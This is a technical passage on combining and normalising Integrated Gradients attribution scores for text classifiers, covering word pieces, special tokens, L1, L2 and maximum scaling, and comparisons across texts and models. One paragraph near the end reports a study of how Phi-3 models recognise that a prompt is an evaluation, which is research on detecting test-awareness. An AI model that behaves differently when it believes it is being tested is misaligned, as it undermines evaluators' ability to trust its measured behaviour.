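Ranking the words by norm puts "plot" second, ahead of "acting" and "dull", although setting its embedding to zero would leave the logit unchanged at 4. Taking the norm also removes the minus sign from the score for "dull". The norms add up to 11.19, which is unrelated to the change of 4 in the logit.

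A token's norm can also change if a programmer rotates every embedding in the same way and adds a layer that rotates them back, even though the new network gives the same output for every text. The token's sum stays the same, because it is the dot product of the token's embedding (minus the baseline) and the average gradient, and rotating both vectors together doesn't change their dot product.

Rotating the embedding space does change the norm. In the toy model, the embedding of "plot", (1, −2), is perpendicular to the weights, (2, 1). If the rotation aligns the first coordinate with the weights, "plot" lies entirely along the second coordinate, where the gradient is 0. Its norm drops from 2.83 to 0, and the norms of "dull", "superb" and "acting" become 2, 5 and 1, the absolute values of their sums. A ranking by norm therefore depends partly on how training happened to orient the embedding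 space.

A norm can give a high score to a token whose coordinates are large but nearly cancel when summed, but as the rotation shows, this cancellation may come from the choice of coordinates. Averaging the coordinates is less harmful than taking a norm because it keeps the signs and ratios of the summed scores. However, in DistilBERT it divides every score by 768, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

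### Joining word pieces

Many displays show scores for tokens rather than whole words. In Captum's question-answering tutorial, *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, the tokeniser splits "empower" into "em" and "power", and the display shades them separately. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) includes a film-review sentence containing "greasiest". Ordinary Integrated Gradients puts the piece "gr" among the top 20% of tokens, while the paper's variant picks "ea". Both methods picked part of the same word, but the token scores make them appear to disagree.

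The rule for coordinates also works for pieces. A word of three pieces in a 768-coordinate model is a block of 2,304 coordinates, and its score is their sum. Other rules are possible, but they can change the order of the words. Suppose that "gr" scores 3, "ea" −2 and "siest" 0, while "junk", a single token elsewhere in the sentence, scores 2:

| Rule for joining pieces | greasiest | junk |
|---|---|---|
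| Sum | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 0.33 | 2 |
| Largest piece | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 5 | 2 |

Only the sum keeps the combined total of 3. The average shrinks a word's score when the tokeniser splits the word, and whether it does so depends on how common the word was in the data used to build the vocabulary, not on the review. The last two rules rank "greasiest" first, although its net contribution is half that of "junk".

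Adding the attributions of a word's pieces also adds their numerical errors. If these errors are independent and of similar size, the error of a three-piece word is about 1.7 times that of a single token. More interpolation steps reduce this error, whereas averaging would only divide the score and its error by the same number.

A program also has to identify which pieces belong together. BERT's tokeniser puts two hash signs before each piece that continues a word, and RoBERTa's marks the pieces that follow a space. Neither convention covers every case. In a review from Seldon's tutorial, BERT's tokeniser splits "don't" and "wasn't" at the apostrophe, into three tokens each. None of these tokens has hash signs, because the tokeniser splits at punctuation before it looks for word pieces. A script that relies on the hash signs would therefore give the "t" its own score, even though it may carry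 part of the negation in a sentiment model.

Most tokenisers can return where each token starts and ends in the original text, so a program can group tokens by the spaces between words. This attaches commas and full stops to the words before them, though a user may prefer to list punctuation separately. Either choice leaves the total attribution unchanged as long as every token goes into exactly one group.

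The same addition works for phrases. In the earlier "not good" example, "not" scored −1 and "good" scored 0, so the phrase scores −1. This describes the model's behaviour better than either word's score.

### Markers and padding

If the baseline keeps the start and end markers, they score 0, so a display can leave them out. In the example output of Transformers Interpret, a package for explaining sentiment classifiers and similar models, the start marker has a score of 0.0.

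In other examples the markers do receive scores. The documentation of TextAttack, a library for attacking text classifiers, uses a baseline with token number 0 at every position. In BERT's standard vocabulary this is the padding token, so the baseline replaces the markers with padding too, and they receive part of the change in output. The markers should have their own entry. Deleting their scores would leave word scores that don't add up to the change in output. Spreading their scores over the words would be worse, because it would credit words with an effect they didn't have.

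A marker scores 0 only for the parts of its embedding that are the same in the baseline. The second half of Captum's BERT tutorial scores word, position and segment embeddings separately. The segment embedding indicates whether a token belongs to the question or the passage. The baseline keeps the markers' word embeddings but assigns every token to the first segment. Two markers then appear among the five highest segment scores for the end of the answer.

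Padding that is the same in text and baseline also scores 0. One of Seldon's sentences, "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you", takes 17 tokens including the markers, and the other 239 positions are padding. Seldon removes the padding before displaying the text. Leaving it in would not affect a sum or a maximum, but it would distort any rule that uses an average or a rank.

### Six ways to normalise

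Raw word scores are in the same units as the model's output, such as logits or probabilities, and normalisation removes those units. Below, sᵢ is the score of word i, D is the output for the text minus the output for the baseline, n is the number of words, and abs is the absolute value.

| Normalisation | Formula | Range | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | sᵢ / D | Unlimited | Zeros and ratios, and signs if D is positive; scores add up to 1 |
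| L1 | sᵢ / Σ abs(sⱼ) | −1 to 1 | Zeros, ratios and signs; absolute values add up to 1 |
| L2 | sᵢ / √(Σ sⱼ²) | −1 to 1 | Zeros, ratios and signs; squares add up to 1 |
| Maximum | sᵢ / max abs(sⱼ) | −1 to 1 | Zeros, ratios and signs; the largest absolute value is 1 |
| Standardising | (sᵢ − mean) / standard deviation | Depends on n | Order and relative distances |
| Ranking | Position of sᵢ in a sorted list | 1 to n | Order |

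The first four divide every score by the same number. For the running example they give:

| Word | Raw score | Share of the total | L1 | L2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −2 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.365 | −0.4 |
| plot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.913 | 1 |
| acting | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.183 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.730 | 0.8 |
| Divisor | | 4 | 8 | 5.477 | 5 |

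The probability scores would give the same four columns, because they are the logit scores times 0.1205. Within this one text the columns contain the same information, and a program that shades words relative to the largest score would shade them the same way using any column. The choice of column matters when someone reads the numbers themselves, when D is small or negative, or when someone compares scores from several texts.

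### Shares of the change in output

Dividing by D turns each score into a percentage of the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used such percentages for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. By completeness, the features of single atoms must account for the other 57%. These percentages are easy to interpret because they treated the baseline's score as about zero, which makes D roughly equal to the prediction score.

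A share above 100% is not an error. "Superb" has 125% of the total because it also had to offset "dull". Trouble starts when praise and complaint nearly cancel. In "warm funny but slow", suppose that the second embedding coordinate of "slow", its amount of complaint, varies while everything else stays the same. The raw score of "funny" is then 2 in every row:

| Complaint in "slow" | Change in logit | Share of "funny" | L1 score of "funny" |
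|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 200% | 0.333 |
| 1.45 | 0.1 | 2,000% | 0.290 |
| 1.55 | −0.1 | −2,000% | 0.282 |

Between the second and third rows, the complaint grows by 0.1 and the share of "funny" changes from 2,000% to −2,000%, because D changes sign while the word's contribution stays the same. Even when D is far from zero, the signs are a problem for negative reviews. If the output is the positive logit and the review lowers it, every word of complaint has a positive share. Shares are therefore safest when the change in output is large compared with the individual scores, as it was for the molecule. Mixed reviews often don't meet that condition.

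It is better to compute D from two runs of the model than by adding up the scores. With ten interpolation steps, the scores for the original "warm funny but slow" add up to 0.84 instead of 1. Dividing them by the measured change of 1 gives shares that total 84%, so the missing 16% is visible. Dividing them by their sum, 0.84, gives shares that total 100%, as it would however bad the approximation was.

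### L1 and absolute shares

The L1 score of "funny" barely moved in the table because its divisor, the sum of the absolute scores, can't shrink through cancellation. This makes L1 a sensible default for numbers that people will read. A score of 0.625 for "superb" means that the word accounts for 62.5% of the total attribution, ignoring sign, and that its effect was positive. The sum of the L1 scores also shows how much the praise and complaint cancel. It is 0.5 for "dull plot superb acting" but only 0.17 for "warm funny but slow", where most of the praise and complaint cancels.

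Some researchers drop the signs. In a case study from *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both text and images, an image and asked it to rate how concrete the word "nature" is from 1 to 5. For each token, they summed the signed attributions over its coordinates, took the absolute value, and divided by the total over all text and image tokens. The image's share was 0.2% for a blank white picture, 4.5% for random noise, and 7.8% and 9.9% for two photographs. With the photographs, the model's answer rose from 3 to 5, while people rated the word 2.92 on average. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model relied more on the image when it was a photograph.

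The case fits their broader results, but absolute shares are weak evidence for that conclusion. If ten image tokens score 1 each, ten others score −1 each, and the text tokens' absolute scores total 80, the image has a 20% share even though its net effect is zero. The case study doesn't include the signed sum over all image tokens, which would show whether the photographs pushed the model towards its answer of 5.

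Taking absolute values also stops numerical errors from cancelling, and Jiang and colleagues used only eight interpolation steps. In the earlier example where the errors for "superb" and "dull" cancelled at 20 steps, the L1 score of "acting" would be 0.17 instead of 0.33.

Without signs, a sentiment display would show "dull" with a 25% share of a positive prediction that it opposed. An absolute share can show how strongly a group of words affected the output. If it appears without its sign, the caption should state that the sign was omitted.

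### L2 in Captum's tutorials

L2 is common in text displays largely because people copy example code. Both Captum tutorials sum each token's coordinates and divide the resulting vector of token scores by its Euclidean length, and TextAttack's example has the same two lines. Enguehard's formula also divides by a norm, ‖SIG‖. The bars usually mean Euclidean length, but the formula doesn't define them or show whether the norm is taken over the token scores or over all their coordinates. In the running example, "superb" would score 0.913 using the token scores and 0.857 using all the coordinates. The choice doesn't change the ratios between words, so it matters only for reproducing the numbers.

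L2 scores are hard to interpret because only their squares add up to 1, and a squared score has no meaning in terms of the output. The score of 0.913 for "superb" could be misread as 91% of something. L2 has no clear advantage over L1 for a reader.

The film-review tutorial explains six short phrases, such as "Best film ever", with 500 steps, and all six completeness gaps are below 0.001. Its table has a column called "Attribution Score", which the code fills with the sum of the L2 scores. A reader could easily mistake this sum for the total change in output. For the two toy reviews, the column would contain 0.73 and 0.31, although the logit rose by 4 and by 1. In the BERT tutorial, it contains 1.43 and 2.00, next to probabilities of 0.72 and 0.73. The sum depends on how evenly the scores are spread and how far they agree in sign. If all n words have the same positive score, the sum is √n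 regardless of the model's output.

The tutorials also store the completeness gap in its original units beside the normalised scores, which are on a different scale. A gap of 0.05 is about 1% of the running example's change in logit but nearly 7% of the 0.73 in the table. The film-review tutorial adds a third scale because it computes attributions for the logit but prints the probability.

Dividing parts of an explanation by different lengths also means their scores can't be compared directly. The BERT tutorial normalises the word, segment and position scores separately. For the start of the answer, the highest position score is 0.50 and the highest word score is 0.41. We can't tell from these scores whether positions mattered more than words, because the two divisors differ and the tutorial prints neither. The segment scores are unusable because the code mistakenly fills their column with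 the word column's values.

The copied lines assume a single text. If a program passes in a batch of several, PyTorch's norm function computes one norm for the whole batch unless the user specifies a dimension. With both toy reviews in one batch, both are divided by 6.36, and "funny" gets 0.314 instead of 0.617, with no sign of the error in the output.

### Maximum scaling and colours

For shading, it makes sense to divide each score by the largest absolute score. Makino and colleagues give the darkest shade to the word with the largest absolute score and lighter shades to words with scores closer to zero. Seldon sets the ends of its pink-to-green scale to plus and minus the largest absolute score, so a score of zero always falls in the pale middle.

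The two ends of the normalised range must be the same distance from zero. A common shortcut instead rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the running example, this gives "plot" a score of 0.29 and "acting" a score of 0.43, so a two-colour scale with its middle at 0.5 would shade both as complaint.

Colours also need a legend, because conventions differ. Makino and colleagues use green for positive scores and red for negative, as does the 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients in its eye scans. But in its figure of classified questions, the 2017 paper uses red for positive, blue for negative and grey for zero.

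One very large score can make the other words' scaled scores too small to see. If "superb" scored 50 instead of 5, the scaled score of "dull" would shrink from −0.4 to −0.04, and a reader would see one dark word in an almost white sentence. The display would correctly show that "superb" dominates, but it would hide the other words' contributions. Some software therefore limits extreme values before scaling. signxai, a package for drawing explanations, clips scores at the 99th percentile of the absolute values and then divides by that percentile.

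Clipping at the 99th percentile works for images with thousands of pixels but hardly works for short texts. In a sentence of 25 words whose two largest absolute scores are 50 and 2, the 99th percentile is about 38.5. Clipping there raises the normalised score of the second word only from 0.04 to 0.05. In a review of 301 words, the same rule clips the three largest scores, which may be enough. Clipped words all look equally strong, so a display should mark them or print their raw scores.

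Maximum scaling also makes noise look important. If the largest score in a text is 0.001, the word with that score still gets the darkest shade. Captum's plotting code warns that the picture may be misleading if the divisor is below 0.00001, but it gives no warning at 0.001. A sensible threshold depends on the model's output. If the output is a probability, a user could leave a text unshaded when no word reaches 0.01.

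A fixed colour range avoids rescaling. DIANNA, a Python library for explanations, colours text on a scale from −1 to 1 by default. This suits probability scores, which are usually well inside that range. With raw logit scores, "acting" at 1 and "superb" at 5 would both get the same colour, the one at the end of the scale.

### Standardising, ranking and softmax

Standardising subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so zero loses its original meaning. A raw score of 0 means that the word made no difference compared with the baseline, whereas a standardised score of 0 means only that the word's score equals the average for its text.

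In the toy model, standardising the scores for the review "superb superb acting" turns a positive score negative. The raw logit scores are 5, 5 and 1. Their mean is 3.67, and the standardised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. "Acting" now has a negative score, which is also the largest in absolute value. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean would keep the signs.

Ranking discards both the sizes of the scores and the zero point. The order also depends on whether the program sorts by signed or absolute score. In "dull plot superb acting", "dull" comes last by signed score and second by absolute score. Captum's BERT tutorial lists the top five tokens by signed score, so a strongly negative token appears only if fewer than five others score higher. Enguehard prints the top 20% of tokens in bold, so a sentence of 25 tokens has five in bold whether one token dominates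 or ten are about equally important. Ranks are useful when a test needs only an order, such as one that deletes words from most to least important, but they are a poor summary for a reader.

Someone who wants positive numbers that add up to 1 might try a softmax. For attributions it is a mistake:

| Word | Raw logit score | Softmax of logit scores | Softmax of probability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
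| dull | −2 | 0.001 | 0.166 |
| plot | 0 | 0.007 | 0.211 |
| superb | 5 | 0.975 | 0.385 |
| acting | 1 | 0.018 | 0.238 |

The softmax removes all the signs and gives "plot" a positive share even though it contributed nothing. The shares also depend on the units of the output. The two sets of raw scores are in exactly the same proportions, but "superb" gets 97.5% from one and 38.5% from the other. In the last column, "dull" appears to provide a sixth of the support for a prediction that it lowered.

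### The order of operations

Some of these steps give different results in a different order. Taking absolute values before joining pieces put "greasiest" ahead of "junk", and adding afterwards could not undo that. Normalising before joining keeps the ratios but spoils the scale. In the same example, maximum scaling of the separate tokens gives "gr" 1 and "junk" 0.67, and after joining, "greasiest" has 0.33 and no word reaches 1. The following order avoids these problems:

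1. Check the completeness gap on the raw attributions, with markers and padding included, and compare the scores at two step counts.
2. Add up the coordinates of each token, keeping the signs.
3. Add up the pieces of each word, and give any marker with a non-zero score its own entry.
4. Normalise, if the use requires it. Maximum scaling suits colours and L1 suits printed numbers. Raw scores for a difference of logits often need no normalisation, since they already have a clear meaning.
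5. Store the raw word scores together with the output at the text, the output at the baseline, the completeness gap and the divisor.

The last step requires storing only a few numbers per text and makes every choice in step 4 reversible. The raw scores −2, 0, 5 and 1 are enough to reproduce all the normalised columns for the running example. The L2 scores alone can be converted to L1 or maximum-scaled scores, but recovering the words' combined contribution of 4 logits also requires the divisor, 5.477.

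## Comparing scores across texts, models and collections

L1, L2 and maximum scaling divide each text's scores by a number computed from those scores. This divisor differs between texts, so some comparisons need raw scores and others need normalised ones.

### Two texts under one model

Scaling every embedding in "dull plot superb acting" to one tenth of its length lowers the logit from 4 to 0.4 and the probability of "positive" from 0.982 to 0.599.

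| Word | Raw logit score, original | Raw logit score, copy | L1, both | L2, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −2 | −0.2 | −0.25 | −0.365 |
| plot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.913 |
| acting | 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.183 |

The normalised scores are identical here because they measure only how the credit is divided among the words. Raw scores measure the amount of credit. Each unit of logit multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 2.7, so "superb" multiplies them by 148 in the original and by 1.65 in the copy. L1-normalised scores are therefore suited to finding which of two reviews depends more on a single word, while raw logit scores show where "superb" contributed more to the prediction.

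Raw probability scores measure amount poorly because the sigmoid flattens at its extremes. "Superb" scores 0.603 in the original and 0.123 in the copy, a ratio of 4.9 instead of 10.

To fit the scores to a colour scale, a program can divide the scores in every text by the same number, such as the 95th percentile of the largest score per text. Weak predictions then look pale. Aghababaei and colleagues get a similar effect by setting the score of the strongest word in each text to the model's output for that text. This shows how strong the prediction is, but the strongest word gets the same score whether it accounts for all of the prediction or a twentieth of it.

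Aghababaei and colleagues' rescaling also means that the word scores no longer add up to the output. The code in the thesis version of their work shifts all the scores equally until they add up to the output, sets those of the opposite sign to the output to zero, and then rescales the rest so that the strongest word's score equals the output. If the output is 0.4 and three words score 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the code changes the scores to 0.4, 0.27 and 0, which add up to 0.67. For a separate analysis of passages that readers had highlighted, the researchers rescaled the remaining scores to add up to the output, which would give 0.24, 0.16 and 0. Anyone interpreting the scores needs to know which rule was used, because the first word scores 0.4 under one and 0.24 under the other.

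### Longer and shorter texts

Suppose a review consists of n words of praise and each adds 1 to the logit. Every word has the same effect however long the review is, but most of the scores shrink:

| Score of each word | n = 4 | n = 25 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw probability | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| L1 (1/n) | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| L2 (1/√n) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
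| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Probability scores shrink in longer texts even without normalisation. From a neutral baseline they can add up to at most 0.5, and that total is divided among more words.

Maximum scaling avoids the problem only because these words all have equal scores. When scores vary, the largest tends to be larger in a longer text. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the largest absolute score is typically about 2.2 standard deviations in a text of 25 words and 3.0 in a text of 250. After division by the maximum, a word at one standard deviation would score 0.45 in the short text and 0.33 in the long one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) gives this growth as a reason not to divide by the maximum when comparing attributions, and notes that normalising for display and normalising for comparison are different goals.

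Multiplying L1 scores by n can correct for length by expressing each word's score as a multiple of the text's average absolute score. "Superb" then gets 0.625 × 4 = 2.5. This works if the words in both texts are equally likely to matter. Adding four words that score 0 leaves the L1 score at 0.625 but doubles the corrected score to 5, although nothing about "superb" has changed. Multiplying L2 scores by √n has the same weakness, but the corrected score rises by only 41%. Raw scores for a difference of logits need no correction for length, so they are the better choice when lengths vary widely.

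Scores may also be less trustworthy for long texts. Aghababaei and colleagues had three psychologists judge the highlighted words in 178 texts, and the ratings got worse as texts grew longer and as the model's output got weaker. Two of the psychologists agreed fairly well with each other but only weakly with the third. The psychologists also judged whether the highlights made sense to a person, not whether they were faithful to the model.

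### Passages of different lengths

The same problem arises when someone compares total scores for sentences or paragraphs. Summing favours long passages, while averaging favours short, dense ones. Some researchers compromise by dividing the sum by the square root of the length.

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, did this for the written reasoning that language models produce before an answer. They split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", computed Integrated Gradients scores for the correct answer, and gave each segment S of N tokens two numbers:

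Strength(S) = Σ abs(sᵢ) / √N

Consistency(S) = abs(Σ sᵢ) / Σ abs(sᵢ)

"Dull plot superb acting" has a strength of 8 / 2 = 4, and "warm funny but slow" has a strength of 3. Consistency is the sum of the absolute values of a passage's L1 scores. Wang and colleagues used absolute values because a mistaken step with a negative score may still be needed to reach the answer.

Longer segments still tend to have higher strengths after the sum of absolute scores is divided by √N. If every token has an absolute score of 1, a segment of 4 tokens has a strength of 2 and a segment of 16 has a strength of 4. Dividing by √N would remove the effect of length for signed scores that scatter randomly around zero, because they partly cancel and the size of their sum grows roughly as √N. Absolute scores can't cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to N.

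*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) gives a different argument for the square root. Dividing by length treats every token as equally valuable evidence, but long texts repeat themselves, so later tokens add less. This may be right for authorship scores. Integrated Gradients, however, already accounts for some of this repetition, because redundant words of praise share one limited rise in the model's output. Dividing by √N as well would adjust for the same redundancy twice.

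Consistency also depends on length. A single token always has a consistency of 1. With equal scores and random signs, the average is 0.375 for 4 tokens and about 0.08 for 100. Wang and colleagues kept the strongest segments, up to 70% of the total strength, and then dropped any with a consistency above 0.8. By chance, one in eight four-token segments would exceed that limit, but almost no long segments would. The selected segments were about a third of all segments but held 45% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues explain that the rejected segments are often repetitions or unfinished thoughts. This is plausible, but both formulas also make long segments more likely to be selected.

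Training on the selected segments raised accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened answers by up to 18%, compared with training on whole traces. This suggests the selection is useful for training, but for comparing the sentences of a review, it is safer to report the signed sum, the absolute sum and N separately.

### Two models

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 3 makes it more confident but doesn't change how it classifies any review. The raw logit scores for "dull plot superb acting" become −6, 0, 15 and 3, but the L1- and L2-normalised scores stay the same. Normalised scores are therefore fairer for comparing two models whose logits tend to differ in size.

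This holds only if the explained output is a logit. For "warm funny but slow", the L1 scores are:

| Word | Logit explained, either model | Probability explained, original | Probability explained, logits tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| funny | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.454 |
| but | −0.083 | −0.058 | 0.021 |
| slow | −0.333 | −0.299 | −0.186 |

Tripling the logits changes the attribution of "but" from slightly negative to slightly positive and reduces the share of "slow" by more than a third. The tripled logits reach the flat part of the sigmoid earlier on the path, which gives more weight to words that affect the logits early. A comparison of two models should therefore attribute the difference between logits, even when each model's users care about the probability.

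Normalising doesn't remove differences caused by the baseline or the output being explained. With the padding baseline from earlier, which has a logit of −1.39, the L1 score of "acting" is 0.155 instead of 0.125. Two models' scores can differ in this way even if both use "the padding token", because each model has learned its own embedding for it. If one model's scores explain the positive logit and the other's explain positive minus negative, words that raise both logits will look important in only one of them.

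Token scores also don't line up when two models' tokenisers split a word differently. For example, one may keep "ailments" as a single token while the other splits it into "ai", "lm" and "ents". Summing the scores of the pieces solves this, and *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) did so before comparing two transformer classifiers with SHAP. *More Than Words* (2021) averaged the scores instead, which shrinks a word's score only in the model that splits it.

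Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ABLE*, aligned scores across 239 language models that use many different tokenisers. They computed gradient times input on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, spread each token's score evenly over its characters, and summed the character scores within each word. They then drew family trees of the models using cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of the scores and so acts like an L2 normalisation over the whole set of questions. The results predicted documented relationships between models with an accuracy of 0.867, against 0.815 for the best alternative, though the alternative matched it on another measure.

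The character rule assigns the score of a space to the word before it, a flaw that matters more for reading single words. Some tokenisers include the space before a word in its token, so " superb" has seven characters. A seventh of its score of 5, about 0.71, would go to the preceding word, "plot". With a tokeniser that leaves out the space, "plot" would stay at 0. Trimming leading spaces before spreading the scores avoids this.

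Training the same architecture a second time can change the scores. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared text classifiers that differed only in their random starting values and found that models with the same predictions still ranked the words differently. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because two trained models agree at most on real texts, not on the blended embeddings between baseline and text.

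Attributions can also differ greatly between kinds of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 tabular datasets and found that feature attributions often differed between models with identical predictions. The study used SHAP on non-text data, and the effect was smaller with another method, so its size may not carry over to sentiment models. Training each model several times is a sensible precaution, because a difference between BERT and an LSTM means little if two BERTs trained from different starting values differ just as much.

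Test results also need care when compared across models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) examined AOPC, a common measure of how far a model's output moves when the highest-scoring words are removed. On short Yelp reviews, the best and worst possible values differed between models. Rescaling each result to its possible range changed the ranking of the models but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model.

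### Two step counts

Comparing raw scores is the better way to check whether more interpolation steps change the result, because normalising hides any error that shrinks all the scores in the same proportion. The right-endpoint rule causes such an error for the probability of "dull plot superb acting", so the L1-normalised scores are the same at every step count.

Normalising can also introduce an error into a word's score when its raw score is correct, because the divisor includes the errors in the other words' scores.

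Tests that use only the ranking of words by score are not very sensitive to the number of interpolation steps. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the results of their word-removal tests hardly changed beyond 50 steps, although the completeness gap kept shrinking until about 300.

### Averaging over a collection

Listing the words that a classifier treats as praise or complaint requires averaging each word's scores over many reviews. The average signed score gives a word's net direction, and the average absolute score gives its typical strength regardless of direction. If "not" scores +2 in half of its reviews and −2 in the other half, its average signed score is 0 and its average absolute score is 2. Reporting both averages distinguishes such words from words that have no effect.

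Summing a word's scores across a collection gives more weight to frequent words than averaging them does. If "good" appears 500 times with an average score of 0.4, its sum is 200. If "masterpiece" appears 10 times with an average score of 3, its sum is 30. "Good" accounts for more of the model's output over the whole collection, but "masterpiece" has more effect where it occurs.

Averages of raw logit differences are usually better than averages of L1 scores. A word like "meh", common in very short reviews, would get a high average L1 score just because the total in each review is divided among few words. All the scores should refer to the same class.

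*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) weights word scores by the square root of the word's frequency in a patient's notes and by inverse document frequency, a standard weight in search engines. Inverse document frequency is usually the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. The study's scores come from attention and word masking, which can give common words high scores even when they don't matter. Weighting by inverse document frequency is hard to justify for Integrated Gradients. A word found in half of 1,000 reviews would get a weight of 0.69 and a name found in only one would get 6.9, so the least reliable average scores would count ten times as much.

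Rare words are a problem even without such weights. Suppose 1,000 words have no effect on average, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. If each word occurs once, the highest average will be about 3.2, enough to top many lists. With three occurrences each it will be about 1.9, and with 25 about 0.65. A minimum count is therefore necessary, and it should count reviews rather than mentions, since five mentions in one review are not independent evidence. A milder option is to divide a word's summed scores by its count plus a constant such as 5. A name that occurs once with a score of 3.5 then gets 0.58, while "masterpiece" still gets 2.

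A bootstrap interval shows how much an average depends on which reviews are in the collection. The program draws whole reviews, rather than single occurrences of a word, at random and with replacement until it has as many as the original collection. It recomputes the averages, repeats the procedure about 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results for each word as the interval. To compare two models, it should use the same draws for both and compute the interval for the difference between their averages. The interval doesn't account for integration error, the choice of baseline or variation between training runs. It also fails for a word found in only one review, because every draw that contains the word gives the same average and the interval has no width.

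Averaging a word's scores over a whole collection can hide differences between contexts. For example, "predictable" may be a complaint about a thriller but praise for a car's brakes. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) pooled scores both over the whole dataset and separately for each type of conversational move, such as a request. The grouped lists did significantly better than the dataset-wide list in word-removal tests. Reviews could naturally be grouped by genre or by whether a negation appears near the word, provided that each group still contains enough texts.

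### Three ways of pooling Integrated Gradients scores

Aghababaei and colleagues extracted word lists from 336 stories about verbal aggression against women. They trained RoBERTa on all the stories until it classified every one correctly, with no separate test set, and listed the 20 highest-scoring words for each class. They overfitted on purpose, so that the model would learn whatever distinguishes the classes in this dataset. Many of the words make sense, such as "boy", "brother" and "husband" for stories with a male aggressor, and "scare" and "afraid" for stories with high fear.

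Others look like accidents. "Pizza" appears in lists for five different labels, including high fear and aggression by a stranger, which suggests that one or a few stories put it there. The list for one class, which has just five stories, includes "dog" and "walk". The thesis describes the pooling as a sum or a mean, which treat rare words very differently. Perfect accuracy on the training texts doesn't rule out accidental associations, because a large network can often memorise random labels as well. Shuffling the labels, retraining and extracting the lists again would show how convincing the words look when the labels are unrelated to the texts.

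The next approach ties the pooled scores to how well the model performs. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, define the score of feature j for a whole dataset as

Cⱼ = mean of [aⱼ × (y − ȳ)] / (σ_f × σ_y)

Here aⱼ is the feature's attribution for one input, y is the true value, ȳ is its mean, and σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true values. These scores add up to the correlation between predictions and true values if the baseline's output is the same for all inputs. By completeness, each prediction is the sum of its attributions plus the baseline's output, and a constant baseline output does not affect the correlation because y − ȳ averages to zero.

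Lelièvre and Chen used 32 random baselines and 32 steps. In one test, a network estimated the contrast of a picture from brain scans of people looking at it, with a correlation of 0.56, and they divided this number among regions of the visual cortex. Their method requires every input position to mean the same thing throughout the dataset. A spot in the brain does, but the third word of a review doesn't. The derivation still works for text if each vocabulary word is a feature, with a score of 0 wherever it is absent. Take four reviews, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative:

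| Review | Label | Word scores | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb acting | 1 | 5, 1 | 6 |
| plot acting | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| dull plot | 0 | −2, 0 | −2 |
| dull acting | 0 | −2, 1 | −1 |

The correlation between logit and label is 0.81. Of this, "superb" contributes 0.41, "dull" 0.32, "acting" 0.08 and "plot" 0. The contribution of "dull" is positive because its negative scores occur in negative reviews, where they help the model predict correctly. "Acting" always scores 1 but occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so it helps little. These contributions measure how much each word helps the classifier's accuracy, not whether the classifier treats the word as praise. If the baseline's output changed with the length of the text, the contributions would not add up to the correlation.

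Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, pooled token scores across 300 generated prompts to study how language models recognise that they are being tested. They asked two sizes of Phi-3 to label each prompt "Evaluation" or "Deployment", then attributed the difference between the two labels' logits to the input tokens, using a zero baseline and 50 steps. They set the scores of their own instructions to zero and dropped tokens that appeared fewer than three times. They called tokens with positive scores "promoters" of the evaluation label and those with negative scores "inhibitors".

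In the smaller model, the top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the total, against about 45% in the larger one. This share doesn't depend on the size of the logits, so it suits comparisons between models, but its meaning depends on whether the total is signed or absolute. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches surface patterns while the larger one reads the prompt as a whole. The concentration is consistent with that conclusion, but two models are limited evidence for a claim about scale, and a few decisive tokens could also be meaningful. Because they required only three occurrences, chance could easily affect their lists of individual tokens.

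### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies of any kind. It asks for the explained output, the definition and grouping of features, the baseline, the path and the approximation error, along with evidence from tests. It also asks whether scores are signed, absolute, clipped, normalised or aggregated before display. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For comparisons of text scores, other researchers need at least the following:

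- **Model and output:** the exact model and tokeniser, the explained class, and whether the output is a probability, a single logit or a difference of logits.
- **Baseline:** what it consists of, which markers it keeps, and its output at the text lengths in the study.
- **Integration:** the rule, the number of steps, the median and largest completeness gaps, and how many texts failed to converge.
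- **Words:** how coordinates and word pieces were combined, where words begin and end, and whether "Good" and "good" count as one word.
- **Scale:** the raw scores, the normalisation and the divisor for each text, with its length and predicted probability.
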